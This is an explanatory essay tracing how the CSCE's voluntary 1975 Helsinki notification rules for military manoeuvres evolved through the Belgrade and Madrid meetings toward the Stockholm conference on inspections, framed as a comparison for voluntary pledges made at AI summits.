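# How the CSCE's Confidence-Building Measures Hardened, from the Helsinki Final Act to the Vienna Document, and What This Implies for AI Summits

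## What did states promise at Helsinki in 1975?

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) was a series of meetings between the communist states of Eastern Europe, the members of NATO and countries on neither side. It opened in Helsinki in July 1973. On 1 August 1975 the leaders of thirty-five states, including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, signed its first agreement, the Helsinki Final Act. The conference became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995.

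The Final Act deals mostly with frontiers, trade and human rights, but in a short part of it the signatories said they would tell one another in advance about their largest military exercises. Diplomats called this a confidence-building measure (CBM), meaning a step that shows other states that an activity is not preparation for attack. The promise was voluntary, and the Act provided no means of checking it. By 1986 the same thirty-five governments had turned it into a firm commitment with on-site inspections, without writing a treaty. Governments at the AI summits held since 2023 have also made largely voluntary pledges, so how the Helsinki promise tightened, and later stopped tightening, is relevant to what one might expect of theirs.

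### Two alliances and a conference

Two armed blocs faced each other across Central Europe. NATO tied the United States and Canada to Western Europe, and the Warsaw Pact tied six Eastern European states to the Soviet Union. Both held large exercises. From across a border, the start of an exercise looks much like the start of a war, because in both cases troops leave their barracks, tanks move forward and headquarters start transmitting by radio. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel writing for the OSCE, traces the Helsinki measures to the fear that an army could use a big exercise as cover for a surprise attack. The Final Act also named the opposite danger, that a government short of information might misread a harmless exercise and react to it.

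According to Mutz (2016), in *The CSCE up to the End of the Cold War*, the change of mood that made a conference possible began with the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962. Each superpower learned that it could not expand at the other's expense, and that trying to might end in nuclear war. Détente, the relaxation of East–West tension in the late 1960s and the 1970s, followed slowly. In Mutz's account, the two sides still disagreed about the same things, but they negotiated more and threatened less. By the end of 1972 West Germany had signed treaties with the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany, the four wartime allies had reached an agreement on Berlin, and the superpowers had concluded their first treaty on strategic arms.

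Soviet leaders had wanted a European security conference since February 1954, when their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, first proposed one, with the United States as only an observer. According to Fry (1993), in *The Helsinki Process*, they hoped to gain influence in Western Europe through a security structure outside the two alliances, and to control Eastern Europe's contacts with the West. They also wanted acceptance of the frontiers and political order that the Second World War and its aftermath had left in Central and Eastern Europe. Even a conference that produced only declarations would have served that purpose because, as Mutz points out, a declaration tends to confirm whatever already exists. Western governments had the opposite interest and came only on conditions, which included the Berlin agreement and parallel talks in Vienna on reducing forces in Central Europe.

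The thirty-five delegations (fifteen from NATO, seven from the Warsaw Pact and thirteen neutral or non-aligned) divided their main business into three "baskets": security; economic and scientific co-operation; and human contacts, information and culture. A decision passed only if no state opposed it, so Malta could hold up a text just as the Soviet Union could. Agreeing on the wording took twenty-two months and 2,341 official sessions, and much of it came from trades between baskets. Fry writes that Soviet negotiators soon gave way on human contacts, including the reunification of divided families, once Western governments had accepted that frontiers were inviolable. The US Department of State's *CSCE/CBM'S* (1977), a secret background paper for the NATO allies, judged that Soviet leaders had come to see the military measures as another concession they had to make to get a Final Act.

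### Why NATO asked and Soviet leaders resisted

As early as 1969, NATO's *List of Issues for Possible Negotiation with the East* included exchanges of observers at manoeuvres, observation posts and advance notification. NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979) later explained why the alliance wanted such measures. Officials had seen two main sources of instability in Europe: the Soviet tendency to put military pressure on other states, and uncertainty about what Soviet forces were doing. Strictly military aims were secondary. Officials mainly thought that concrete measures would give some substance to a security basket that otherwise contained only declarations, and might strengthen the independence of Eastern European and certain neutral countries.

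Sources disagree about who pushed hardest for the measures. The State Department's analysts called them essentially an American invention. Darilek (1998) credits the neutral and non-aligned states, which resented their exclusion from the Vienna force talks and wanted something in the security basket besides principles. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE)* (1975), a fact sheet American officials wrote that July, comes close to his view, stating that the smaller European countries had urged these "modest but significant" steps. Darilek's account fits the records better, at least for the last stage of the talks. When the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, proposed in January 1975 to get down to business and start with the conference, the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, replied, "Is the CSCE business?"

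The strongest Soviet objections came from the armed forces. The US Department of State reported that Soviet military advisers saw advance notice as a ploy to help Western intelligence get its equipment into place, and viewed visiting observers similarly. The Soviet government had earlier denounced President Dwight D. Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for an "open skies" agreement, with unrestricted reconnaissance flights and observers on the ground, as an attempt to legitimize espionage. Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, adds another motive. The Warsaw Pact had the larger conventional forces, and fully accepting the Western proposals would have curtailed the Soviet Union's freedom to put military pressure on its own restive allies, much the same freedom NATO hoped to narrow.

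But NATO members had little interest in intrusive measures either. They proposed nothing that would limit military activity or hamper their plans for reinforcing Europe, and they chose measures whose observance they could judge "without onerous requirement for verification". Soviet refusal alone therefore does not explain the lack of inspections at Helsinki.

### The bargaining over numbers

*Concluding CSCE, January 1975–July 1975*, a chapter of the State Department's *Foreign Relations* series, contains American records of the final negotiations. At the January meeting, a British official, C. C. C. Tickell, said the West could move towards the Soviet position by making the obligation less binding or by loosening the figures for troops and territory. Kissinger preferred to loosen the figures, asking, "What's the point of this if it is not binding?"

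Seventeen days later, in Geneva, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, responded to Kissinger. The West wanted notice of manoeuvres up to 500 kilometres inside Soviet territory. Gromyko called that "fantastic" and offered 100. He wanted notice to be required only for manoeuvres involving at least an army corps, some 30,000 to 35,000 men. He said that one regiment might be a terrible force for Luxembourg, but the Soviet Union did not notice five divisions moving from winter to summer quarters. With a lower threshold, he argued, both sides would have to build skyscrapers for the staff who wrote the reports. He also asked Kissinger not to discount the idea of voluntary notice, which he said Callaghan had already raised in Moscow. The West had first proposed 60 days' notice, and the Soviets had countered with 5.

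The states made a voluntary pledge to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. In the Soviet Union, the pledge covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. Tickell had offered two alternatives, and the West conceded something on both. It is hard to say how much of a defeat this was. The US Department of State later described voluntariness as a preference that the United States and the Soviet Union shared, which is hard to reconcile with Kissinger's question.

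### The rules on manoeuvres

Under the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975), states "will notify" all the other signatories of any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops, including amphibious and airborne troops. The *Final Act* sets no threshold for tanks, guns or aircraft. States give notice through the usual diplomatic channels at least 21 days before the start, with the name and purpose of the manoeuvre, the states taking part, the type and strength of their forces, the area and the expected dates. For a manoeuvre arranged less than 21 days ahead, a state need only give notice at the earliest opportunity, and the *Final Act* does not limit the size or frequency of these late manoeuvres.

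The duty to give notice covers manoeuvres in Europe and its adjoining seas and airspace, with one large exception. A state whose territory extends beyond Europe must give notice only of manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of a frontier shared with or facing another European signatory. In practice this favoured the Soviet Union and Turkey, and it left most of the European Soviet Union uncovered. Even within that strip, no notice is required where the area also touches the frontier of a non-European state that did not sign. NATO officials therefore counted a 1978 Soviet manoeuvre in the Caucasus as one the Soviet Union had announced voluntarily.

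States "may", rather than "will", announce manoeuvres below the threshold, with special regard for neighbours of the exercise area. They may also, "at their own discretion", announce major movements, which are transfers of forces rather than exercises. Military planners worry about movements at least as much as exercises, since an attacker has to bring troops forward. Making these announcements voluntary left a loophole that tempted the West too. According to Unredacted's *Tanks participating in the Reforger 83 "military movement"* (2014), which draws on declassified cables, American advisers believed they could avoid giving notice of Reforger, a large NATO exercise, by describing it as a movement.

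Under the Final Act, states "will invite" others to send observers to military manoeuvres, but "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis". The inviting state decides how many observers may come and what they may do. A government could announce a manoeuvre of 40,000 troops and invite nobody, because the drafters did not tie invitations to notices.

The Helsinki measures also did not provide for verification. A government that suspected its neighbour of hiding an exercise could ask through its embassy or check its own satellite pictures, if it had any, but it had no right to send anyone to look.

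### Voluntary twice over

The signatories recognised in the preamble to these rules that the measure "rests upon a voluntary basis". How much that phrase weakened the commitment depends on what kind of promise the Final Act was.

A legally binding commitment is normally a treaty, which parliaments ratify and governments register with the United Nations. A state that breaks it violates international law. A politically binding commitment is a firm undertaking between governments that no court can enforce. A state that breaks it has broken its word, and the others may confront it and retaliate in other dealings. A state that does not carry out a voluntary measure breaks no commitment.

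The Final Act as a whole is politically binding. No parliament ratified it and no government registered it as a treaty, but in its closing lines the leaders declared their "determination to act in accordance with" its provisions. Lachowski finds it odd that the Soviet Union insisted on a voluntary basis for the military measures, because the whole document was already voluntary in the sense that no law compelled anyone to keep it. He calls the result "double voluntariness" and reads it as a sign of how reluctant the Soviet Union was to agree to the measures at all.

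The phrase "voluntary basis" still left governments with some obligation. In the line before it, they accepted "the responsibility of each of them" to carry out the measure, and they wrote that they "will" give notice of large manoeuvres. The State Department's analysts concluded that some of the measures were less voluntary than others. Both a government that kept an exercise quiet and its critics could therefore cite the preamble.

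Eastern governments used this looseness selectively. In late 1975, NATO (1975) reported that they were presenting the declaration of principles, with its promise on frontiers, as virtual international law. That October, a writer in the Soviet magazine *New Times* stressed that all the confidence measures were voluntary, even though they were in the same document as the declaration and had the same legal status.

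### Six ways a pledge can harden

Governments can tighten a pledge like this by changing its wording, threshold, notice period, geographic area, means of verification and the right to refuse inspectors. In the table, "soft" means each state decides for itself, "partly hard" means there is a common rule but states can avoid it, and "hard" means there is a common rule that states cannot avoid.

| Dimension | What it measures | Helsinki, 1975 | Score |
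|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | How firmly states commit themselves | "Will" notify, but on "a voluntary basis" | Partly hard |
| Threshold | The size at which the duty begins | Above 25,000 troops; smaller exercises optional | Partly hard |
| Notice | How early the warning comes | 21 days, or less for exercises arranged late | Partly hard |
| Area | The territory that the duty covers | Europe, but only a 250 km strip of the Soviet Union and Turkey | Partly hard |
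| Verification | Whether other states can check | No provision | Soft |
| Right of refusal | Whether a state may turn checkers away | Unlimited; even observers need an invitation | Soft |

The three figures left states plenty of room to keep an exercise quiet. In the Stockholm rules of 1986, the same states roughly halved the threshold and doubled the notice period.

The State Department's analysts thought the terms mattered less than the reasoning the Soviet Union had formally accepted with them, which was that regular information about manoeuvres could prevent misunderstandings and so reduce tension. But they doubted that the Soviet armed forces had accepted this reasoning. In the last days of the talks the political leadership, anxious to finish, had apparently excluded its military advisers and left them with a document they still had serious reservations about.

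The clauses on future steps gave those officers some reason for concern. The signatories promised to further consider giving notice of troop movements. They recognised that experience with the first measures "could lead to developing and enlarging" them, and they agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to review how each state had kept its promises.

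## How did follow-up meetings produce a mandate for binding measures?

After signing the Final Act, Soviet leaders spoke well of the measures their officers had resisted. Leonid Brezhnev, general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, told the Helsinki summit that the conference had added military détente to political détente. The Soviet news agency TASS devoted nearly one of its four and a half pages on the Act to the measures, according to a declassified American report that Unredacted (2014) put online.

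Practice lagged behind. Late in 1975, NATO recorded that Eastern governments had so far announced no major manoeuvres and invited no observers. By January 1976, NATO members had announced seven exercises, including every one above the 25,000-troop threshold, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1976), the British Parliament's record.

### How governments applied the rules

According to a May 1977 conference paper held by the Italian research institute IAI (1977), governments had announced 21 manoeuvres by that March: thirteen within NATO, three within the Warsaw Pact and five in Switzerland, Sweden and Yugoslavia. About two thirds involved fewer than 25,000 troops, so the hosts had not promised to announce them. They invited observers to nine of the manoeuvres.

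SIPRI's *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1984), the yearbook of a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts about 130 notices of 100 manoeuvres for the whole period to the end of 1983, as several states often announced the same one. NATO hosts invited observers to almost all of their manoeuvres, while Warsaw Pact hosts and the neutral and non-aligned states each did so for about half of theirs. The Warsaw Pact figure is less significant than it looks because, as Lachowski notes, its invitations generally left out NATO members. Hansard (1984) records a British defence minister telling Parliament in July 1984 that the Warsaw Pact had last invited NATO observers to a major manoeuvre in 1979.

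The notices also differed in how much detail they gave. SIPRI's *The CSCE and a European disarmament conference*, a chapter of the institute's 1982 yearbook, lists the 1981 notices in an appendix. They cover ten manoeuvres, seven by NATO members and one by the Soviet Union. For Certain Encounter, an exercise of about 70,000 troops in West Germany, the hosts named the headquarters in command and the divisions taking part, gave the dates troops would be away from their garrisons, and invited observers. The Soviet notice omitted the exercise's name and the number of troops.

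David Barton, writing for SIPRI, called this record good and a hopeful sign for stricter rules. Lachowski calls it generally disappointing, although he accepts that the Soviet bloc's conduct was formally correct. Both judgements can be true because the Final Act demanded so little that a government could comply and still tell its neighbours almost nothing. Western delegations later blamed the poor results largely on the text itself.

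### The exercises around Poland

The weakness of the text mattered most in Poland. In August 1980 Polish workers formed Solidarity, a trade union outside the Communist Party's control. That month East Germany announced that about 40,000 troops would hold an exercise called Waffenbrüderschaft-80 ("Brotherhood in Arms") on its territory and in nearby parts of the Baltic in the first half of September.

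In the spring of 1981, four Warsaw Pact armies held another exercise, Soyuz-81 ("Union"), in Poland without giving notice. The explanation was that it did not exceed 25,000 troops, but no other government had the right to send anyone to verify the number.

On 14 August 1981 the Soviet Union announced a third exercise, to run from 4 to 12 September, giving exactly the 21 days' notice that the Final Act called for. The announcement gave the purpose as better co-ordination between branches of the armed forces. It gave the location as the Byelorussian and Baltic military districts and the Baltic Sea, an area that Lachowski reckons was about as large as Poland. It left out the exercise's name and troop strength, although the Final Act asked for both. The name, Zapad ("West"), appeared later in the Soviet press, and Lachowski puts the strength at around 100,000 troops. The omission looks deliberate,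 because Soviet officials could supply troop numbers when they wished. In 1983 they announced three manoeuvres and gave a number for each, including one of 23,000 troops that they had no duty to announce.

Notice of an exercise reassures a neighbour if it shows that the activity is routine and will end on a known date. But the exercises of 1980 and 1981 were also meant for Poles to see. They could read the notice of August 1981 as a warning that Soviet troops would gather next door in three weeks, in a number Moscow chose not to reveal. The Final Act set no limit on how many troops could take part, how close to a frontier they could come or how often they could return. A government could obey every rule and still leave its neighbour wondering whether the exercise would end in an invasion like that of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

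Lachowski concludes that governments could easily use the procedures for pressure and even blackmail. He cites the Norwegian analyst Johan Jørgen Holst, who thought the purpose of the first measures was to "inhibit the political exploitation of military force". By that standard, they failed in Poland. Fuller notices would not have helped much, because disclosing the details of an exercise does little to make it less threatening. Limits on the size of exercises, or a right for foreign officers to inspect them, might have done more.

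### Belgrade agrees to meet again

Governments had already tried once to improve the rules, at the first follow-up meeting, in Belgrade from October 1977 to March 1978. Fry reports that, on the evidence reviewed there, every state had met its duty to announce manoeuvres above 25,000 troops. NATO members proposed extending the duty to exercises of 10,000 to 25,000 troops and to major movements of ground forces, requiring more information in each notice, and setting rules for the treatment of observers. The neutral and non-aligned states made similar proposals.

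Soviet delegates preferred broad political undertakings. They asked for a treaty against the first use of nuclear weapons, another meant to keep Spain out of NATO, a joint renunciation of the neutron bomb, and a ceiling of 50,000 to 60,000 men on manoeuvres. The ceiling would have constrained mainly NATO. Of the 100 manoeuvres that governments announced up to 1983, SIPRI counted six with more than 60,000 troops, and five of those were NATO's.

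None of these proposals got far, because the meeting was mostly an argument about human rights. President Jimmy Carter had put them at the centre of American foreign policy, and Soviet and Czechoslovak police had arrested citizens monitoring their governments' compliance with the Final Act. The American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, named victims and the states responsible. His Soviet counterpart, Yuli Vorontsov, called this interference in internal affairs and threatened to break up the meeting. Yugoslavia, Romania and Sweden tried one last time to save the military part by proposing a separate working group on confidence-building measures. The Soviet Union showed little interest in a group limited to these measures, and the NATO members objected to progress on military security without equal progress on human rights.

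Delegates at Belgrade considered more than 90 proposals and adopted none. The head of the Swiss delegation, Rudolf Bindschedler, rated the meeting 1 per cent success and 99 per cent failure.

His 1 per cent was important, however. At a preparatory meeting that summer, the states had agreed on a book of procedures, known as the Yellow Book. Under its rules, the main meeting could not close until they had adopted a concluding document and set the time and place of another meeting. When they could agree on nothing else, they still had to schedule the next meeting, and they set it for 11 November 1980 in Madrid.

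### France proposes a new conference

While the Belgrade meeting was failing, France put forward a different plan. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* traces it to a government statement of 25 January 1978, which ended France's long refusal to take part in arms control talks. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing explained the plan at the United Nations that May. The thirty-five signatories of the Final Act would hold a conference in two phases, the first on confidence-building measures and the second on reducing conventional forces from the Atlantic to the Urals. French officials regarded the East's advantage in conventional forces as a main source of instability in Europe.

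The plan also suited France and the neutral and non-aligned states because they had no seat at the Vienna force talks, which had produced nothing since 1973.

French diplomats took the idea first to the European Community's nine members rather than to NATO, because they wanted a distinctly European project. The Nine supported the first phase and left the second for later. They endorsed the conference publicly on 20 November 1979, and NATO's ministers did so a few weeks later. That December, NATO decided to station new American intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

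### Madrid opens because it has to

Détente had largely collapsed by the time delegates reached Madrid to prepare the second follow-up meeting. Soviet negotiators wanted much less time for reviewing past conduct than the Belgrade meeting had allowed. The preparatory talks overran by six weeks, and on the night of 10 November 1980 delegates stopped the conference clock at two minutes to midnight to gain time. They still had no agenda the next day, but the Spanish government opened the meeting anyway at 11:45 p.m., with a two-minute speech by its foreign minister.

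Three days later the delegates accepted a timetable proposed by Yugoslavia, Austria, Sweden and Cyprus. To get it, Western governments agreed to a shorter review and gave up the automatic requirement to arrange another meeting after Madrid.

The fixed date had brought thirty-five governments together less than a year after the invasion of Afghanistan, when several of them might have preferred to stay away. It did not give them anything to agree on, and the concession over the next meeting showed that they could bargain away even the practice of meeting. The meeting had no firm end date. Governments had intended to finish in early March 1981, but no state would take the blame for a breakdown, and SIPRI observed a year later that the longer they went on without a result, the harder it became to stop.

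### Improving the old rules or replacing them

In December 1980 delegates put forward three approaches to military security. Eight neutral and non-aligned delegations proposed improving the Helsinki rules by lowering the notification threshold from 25,000 to 18,000 troops, covering troop movements as well as manoeuvres, and requiring notice of naval exercises with more than 5,000 amphibious troops or ten major landing vessels. States would also be more open about military spending. The measures would remain voluntary. Supporters argued that a modest improvement soon was better than years of negotiation over a more ambitious agreement.

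Poland, on behalf of the Warsaw Pact, proposed a conference that would begin with simple, voluntary measures like the existing ones and move gradually to disarmament. Any state could raise any proposal. Western delegations expected such a conference to produce speeches and declarations of intent.

France made its own plan more precise by asking the Madrid meeting to fix four criteria before any conference could begin: the new measures had to be militarily significant, binding, open to appropriate verification, and applicable from the Atlantic to the Urals. The British delegation described the result as "an arms control regime of openness", with regular information on garrison locations, military movements and every formation of division size or larger.

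Western governments refused to discuss the neutral states' improvements because they did not want to build on voluntary rules that they considered militarily insignificant. A threshold of 18,000 troops and notice of movements might have been within reach by 1981, and SIPRI called them a considerable improvement. By holding out, the West left the weaker Helsinki rules in force for five more years, with no assurance of anything better. It eventually obtained inspections and a lower threshold than the neutral states had asked for.

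The French draft and the final 1983 text, both printed in SIPRI's yearbooks, are similar enough to support Kosaka's view that the mandate mostly followed the French design.

| Criterion | Helsinki, 1975 | French draft, December 1980 | Madrid mandate, September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Manoeuvres above 25,000 troops | "Of significance in military terms" | "Of military significance" |
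| Commitment | Voluntary | "Binding" | "Politically binding" |
| Verification | None | "Appropriate verification" | "Adequate forms of verification which correspond to their content" |
| Area | Europe, but only a 250 km strip of the Soviet Union and Turkey | "From the Atlantic to the Urals" | "The whole of Europe", with adjoining sea and air space |

The first three criteria caused relatively little trouble, and according to Fry, delegates had tentatively accepted them by July 1981. Governments could agree that verification should be "adequate" without agreeing on what it would involve, as they had often done in other arms control talks. It was harder to be this vague about a line on a map.

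### The price of reaching the Urals

The Helsinki exception for large states left about 80 per cent of the European Soviet Union outside the rules. SIPRI explains that some Western governments did not care much about this in 1975 because they saw it as roughly balanced by the exemption of American and Canadian territory. The exception became harder to defend once the West sought measures of real military value, since Soviet reinforcements would gather in the uncovered territory. Eastern delegations replied that the 250-kilometre strip was a settled principle and should apply to any new measures too.

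Brezhnev changed this position in February 1981, when he told the Communist Party congress that the Soviet Union would apply the measures to all of its European territory if Western states extended the zone "accordingly". But NATO's European members had no comparable territory to add. An obvious candidate for the Western extension was the sea and air around Europe, through which American forces would arrive in a war.

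Negotiators considered two ways of doing this. The geographical approach was to draw a boundary in the surrounding waters and require notice of military activities inside it, much as on land. This would have exposed a good deal of NATO's naval activity. The functional approach was to count an activity at sea or in the air only if it was connected with an activity in Europe. In March 1981 the neutral and non-aligned states proposed covering Europe "with the adjoining sea area and air space", which neither alliance accepted. In July the Western states offered the functional version, limited to activities that formed an integral part of a notifiable exercise on land, but the East refused. Fry adds that a Soviet demand to include North America ended the chance of finishing that summer.

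The neutral and non-aligned states found a solution in December 1981 with a draft that adopted the Western text from July and left the remaining details to the future conference. The final mandate covers activities at sea and in the air only where they both "affect security in Europe" and form part of activities within Europe that the states agree to notify. A footnote extends "sea area" to the adjoining ocean.

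The Soviet Union thus gave up an exemption for four fifths of its European territory in exchange for wording about the ocean that still excluded independent naval exercises, however large. The exchange looks so uneven that Soviet leaders must have been bargaining for more than the zone.

### Martial law and the missile dispute

The neutral and non-aligned states tabled their draft, known as RM39, on 16 December 1981. Three days earlier the Polish government had imposed martial law and suspended civil liberties. When the meeting resumed in February 1982, most Western foreign ministers came to condemn it. The Soviet delegation now wanted to negotiate on RM39, but the NATO members refused to do so until the Polish government ended martial law, released Solidarity's leaders and other prisoners, and held talks with the Church and the union. Their delegates sat in silence during the drafting sessions.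 On 12 March the meeting adjourned for eight months.

Western governments came back in November, although Poland had not met the conditions. They asked instead for a genuine effort by the East and added five amendments to the draft. Relations had improved little, and Kosaka links the return to the missiles that NATO was due to install from late 1983. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched against the missiles in cities such as London and Bonn, and a new conference would let Western European governments show their voters that they were serious about arms control. These governments also wanted to maintain some dialogue with the East while the superpowers quarrelled.

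Public pressure created a need for some visible arms control, and the French proposal happened to be available, with its criteria already written. The protesters were not asking for notice of manoeuvres. SIPRI remarked that most people had never heard of confidence-building measures and that there was no strong public pressure for these measures in particular.

According to Kosaka, Soviet leaders hoped to use the same conference to hinder the deployment, so they wanted loose terms of reference that would leave room for debate about nuclear weapons and little for strict verification. Kosaka relies mainly on British, French and American archives, so the evidence for Soviet motives is less direct than for Western ones. But Fry independently reports that West Germany and the Soviet Union both wanted an early conference, each apparently believing that it would help their opposite aims over the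 missiles. The Soviet Union may have accepted an uneven bargain on the zone because starting the conference before the missiles arrived mattered more to it than the rules the conference would write.

### Human rights and the last concessions

Western governments had said from the start of 1981 that they would accept a military conference only alongside substantial commitments on human rights. This gave them leverage over the Soviet Union, which wanted the conference but disliked the commitments. In March 1983 the neutral and non-aligned states revised RM39 to include some Western wording on trade unions, religion and journalists. The East accepted the revision on 6 May, provided nobody changed it. The West wanted to change four words and add two passages, one against the jamming of foreign radio and one arranging a meeting of experts on human contacts, such as family visits and emigration.

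The neutral states said they had done their part. In June the Spanish prime minister, Felipe González, invited the heads of delegation to his residence and offered a compromise that split the remaining points between the two sides. The United States accepted it "reluctantly". On 1 July the Soviet delegate, Anatoly Kovalev, agreed to work within it, reversing his government's firm opposition to the experts' meeting. The final document also committed states to "effectively ensure" the right of individuals to know and act upon their rights. Western delegates valued this as support for the monitoring groups whose members Soviet courts had imprisoned.

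By 15 July 1983, only Malta was still blocking agreement. It demanded a special meeting on Mediterranean security but gave in when the other thirty-four states decided to hold the closing session with or without Malta. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Foreign ministers who had come to Madrid to celebrate the agreement spoke about the airliner instead, but none withdrew from the agreement, and the document is dated 6 September.

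### What the mandate left open

The states had agreed to hold a Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament in Europe, beginning in Stockholm. Its first stage would deal only with measures to reduce the risk of military confrontation. A later follow-up meeting would consider whether to go on to disarmament.

The mandate settled two of the six dimensions on which a pledge can harden, the wording and the area. It set no threshold or notice period, and no government had yet accepted any new duty to announce its activities. It required verification but left the form open and did not specify whether a state could refuse inspectors. Because verification had only to "correspond to" the content of the measures, weak measures would need only weak checks.

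The Madrid concluding document did set dates for the next meetings. A preparatory meeting would open in Helsinki on 25 October 1983 and last no more than three weeks. The Stockholm conference would open on 17 January 1984, and a third follow-up meeting would assess its progress in Vienna from 4 November 1986. The Madrid meeting had run two and a half years past its planned finish, but these dates gave the Stockholm negotiators something closer to a deadline. Few observers expected much from the Stockholm conference. In March 1984, SIPRI's Barton predicted years of posturing and discarded compromises, and perhaps at best a modest expansion of the Helsinki measures.

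## Why did the Soviet Union accept inspections in 1986?

For more than a year, the Stockholm conference went much as Barton had predicted. Delegates from the two alliances talked about different things, and Soviet negotiators refused to let foreign officers inspect Soviet territory. Then, on 29 August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to Stockholm and announced that his government would accept inspections. He had argued against them in Moscow that summer but was overruled.

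### The only talks still running

In November 1983 West Germany's parliament voted to accept the new American missiles. Soviet delegates walked out of the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, and by mid-December the East had also broken off the talks on strategic arms and the Vienna talks on forces in Central Europe. That left the Stockholm conference, which had not yet begun, as the only East–West arms negotiation. Veterans of the Madrid meeting were as pessimistic as Barton. Lundin, a former Swedish diplomat who worked on disarmament at the time, recalls in *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* (2019) that they insisted Stockholm would produce nothing significant.

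Kosaka describes how French diplomats used the opening date fixed at Madrid to bring ministers from both sides together. The French foreign minister, Claude Cheysson, said he would almost certainly attend. His West German counterpart, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, was willing to go if he was not alone, and the rest of the European Community followed. The US Secretary of State, George Shultz, was unenthusiastic in September but agreed in December. Swedish diplomats had meanwhile argued to Moscow that it should send Gromyko because Western governments were inclined to send their ministers.

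Gromyko attacked the West in his public speech but privately agreed with Shultz on more frequent contacts and on restarting the Vienna force talks, which resumed in March. The deputy director of a Soviet institute for American studies said that his government would not have agreed to this in bilateral talks. At a conference of thirty-five states, Gromyko could start negotiating again without appearing to give way to the United States over the missiles.

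### Declarations against procedures

NATO members proposed six measures in January 1984. States would exchange information about their forces, forecast their military activities for the year ahead, give notice of each activity, invite observers, accept inspections and improve their means of communication. NATO wanted 45 days' notice of any activity involving more than 6,000 troops outside their garrisons.

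The Warsaw Pact also had six proposals: a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, a treaty renouncing the use of force, a freeze and then cuts in military spending, a ban on chemical weapons in Europe, nuclear-free zones, and some development of the Helsinki measures. Western diplomats called most of these "declaratory" because they were promises about intentions or policy with no procedure for checking them. Kosaka reads them as aimed mainly at NATO's missiles. A pledge against first use would also have weakened NATO's strategy, which relied on threatening to use nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack. Only the proposal to develop the Helsinki measures overlapped with NATO's list.

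Besides their general habit of secrecy, the Soviet armed forces resisted NATO's measures because their exercises rehearsed their war plan, and foreign officers who watched closely could work it out. Early in the conference the chief Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, tried to persuade Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the General Staff, that notification and openness would help the Soviet Union by exposing NATO's aggressive policies. According to Grinevsky's memoir, which Lundin quotes, Ogarkov unfolded a map of a recent Warsaw Pact exercise, on which five black arrows ran into West Germany from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Shading along the frontier marked where Soviet forces would make tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. "We shall open the offence ourselves," Ogarkov said, explaining that the Soviet Union would not wait to be attacked as it had been in 1941.

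Western officers also had secrets to protect. American commanders wanted complete freedom for their fleets and opposed any duty to announce naval movements. When Lundin suggested allowing larger exercises if states announced them far in advance, Western governments objected that they needed to call large alert exercises without warning. The Helsinki practice was to feed observers well and tell them little, and some commanders joked that CBM stood for "calorie building meals". Many commanders on both sides were content with this practice.

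### Trading a promise for procedures

The treaty on the non-use of force was the Eastern proposal the West could most easily accept, since the United Nations Charter already forbids the use of force between states. In the spring of 1984 the European Community's foreign ministers backed discussing it if the East would discuss concrete measures in return. Italy's foreign minister took the offer to Moscow. President Ronald Reagan made the same offer in a letter to the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, that April, and repeated it in a speech to the Irish parliament in June.

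The exchange turned out well for the West. Robert Barry, who led the American delegation from late 1985, described the result to a congressional commission, the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, in its *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986). He said the final text on force brought in human rights, terrorism and opposition to the Brezhnev doctrine, the Soviet claim to a right to intervene in other communist states. "We managed to steal the content of the document from them," he said. Eastern delegates lost interest in the text as these additions accumulated. Barry was defending his agreement before legislators worried that he had neglected human rights, so he had reason to play down what the Soviet side received. But Soviet leaders still got some of what they wanted, because they could say that the conference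 had adopted a Soviet idea.

Delegates did not agree on how to discuss the trade until December 1984. Sweden and Finland proposed working groups in June, the Soviet delegation refused, and the Finns tried again in the autumn. One group then took the subjects already in the Final Act, such as notification and observers, and the other took the new subjects, including both the non-use of force and inspections. This made it hard for Soviet delegates to press for the non-use of force while refusing to discuss inspections.

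In early 1985 both sides submitted detailed drafts. The Warsaw Pact offered figures for the first time, proposing 30 days' notice of exercises involving 20,000 or more ground troops. This was a little stricter than the Helsinki rule, and it came before Mikhail Gorbachev took over from Chernenko in March.

### An outline for the summit

That July, Gorbachev replaced Foreign Minister Gromyko with Eduard Shevardnadze, who had no diplomatic experience. According to Hotta's *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (2021), Shevardnadze made more use of his colleagues' ideas and gave negotiators on the spot more discretion. This was a considerable change for Grinevsky in Stockholm, whose earlier instructions, as Lundin summarises them, had been to muddle through and keep the conference going.

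The two superpowers were also preparing for their first summit in six years, in Geneva in November 1985, and wanted it to produce a visible result, but their nuclear talks were stuck. On 3 July Shultz suggested to the Soviet ambassador in Washington that they start drafting the Stockholm agreement, and at the end of the month Shevardnadze proposed having an outline ready. The American negotiator, James Goodby, flew to Moscow in early September. A few days later, in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985), he said that the political will for progress now existed.

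Goodby and Grinevsky agreed that the final document would cover four subjects: the non-use of force; notification, with related information and verification; observation of some activities; and constraints, including the exchange of annual plans. They then reorganized the working groups to cover only these subjects. The other delegations accepted the arrangement on 14 October as a "gentlemen's agreement". Proposals such as the pledge against first use of nuclear weapons thus dropped out of the negotiation without being formally rejected, which probably made them easier for Soviet leaders to give up.

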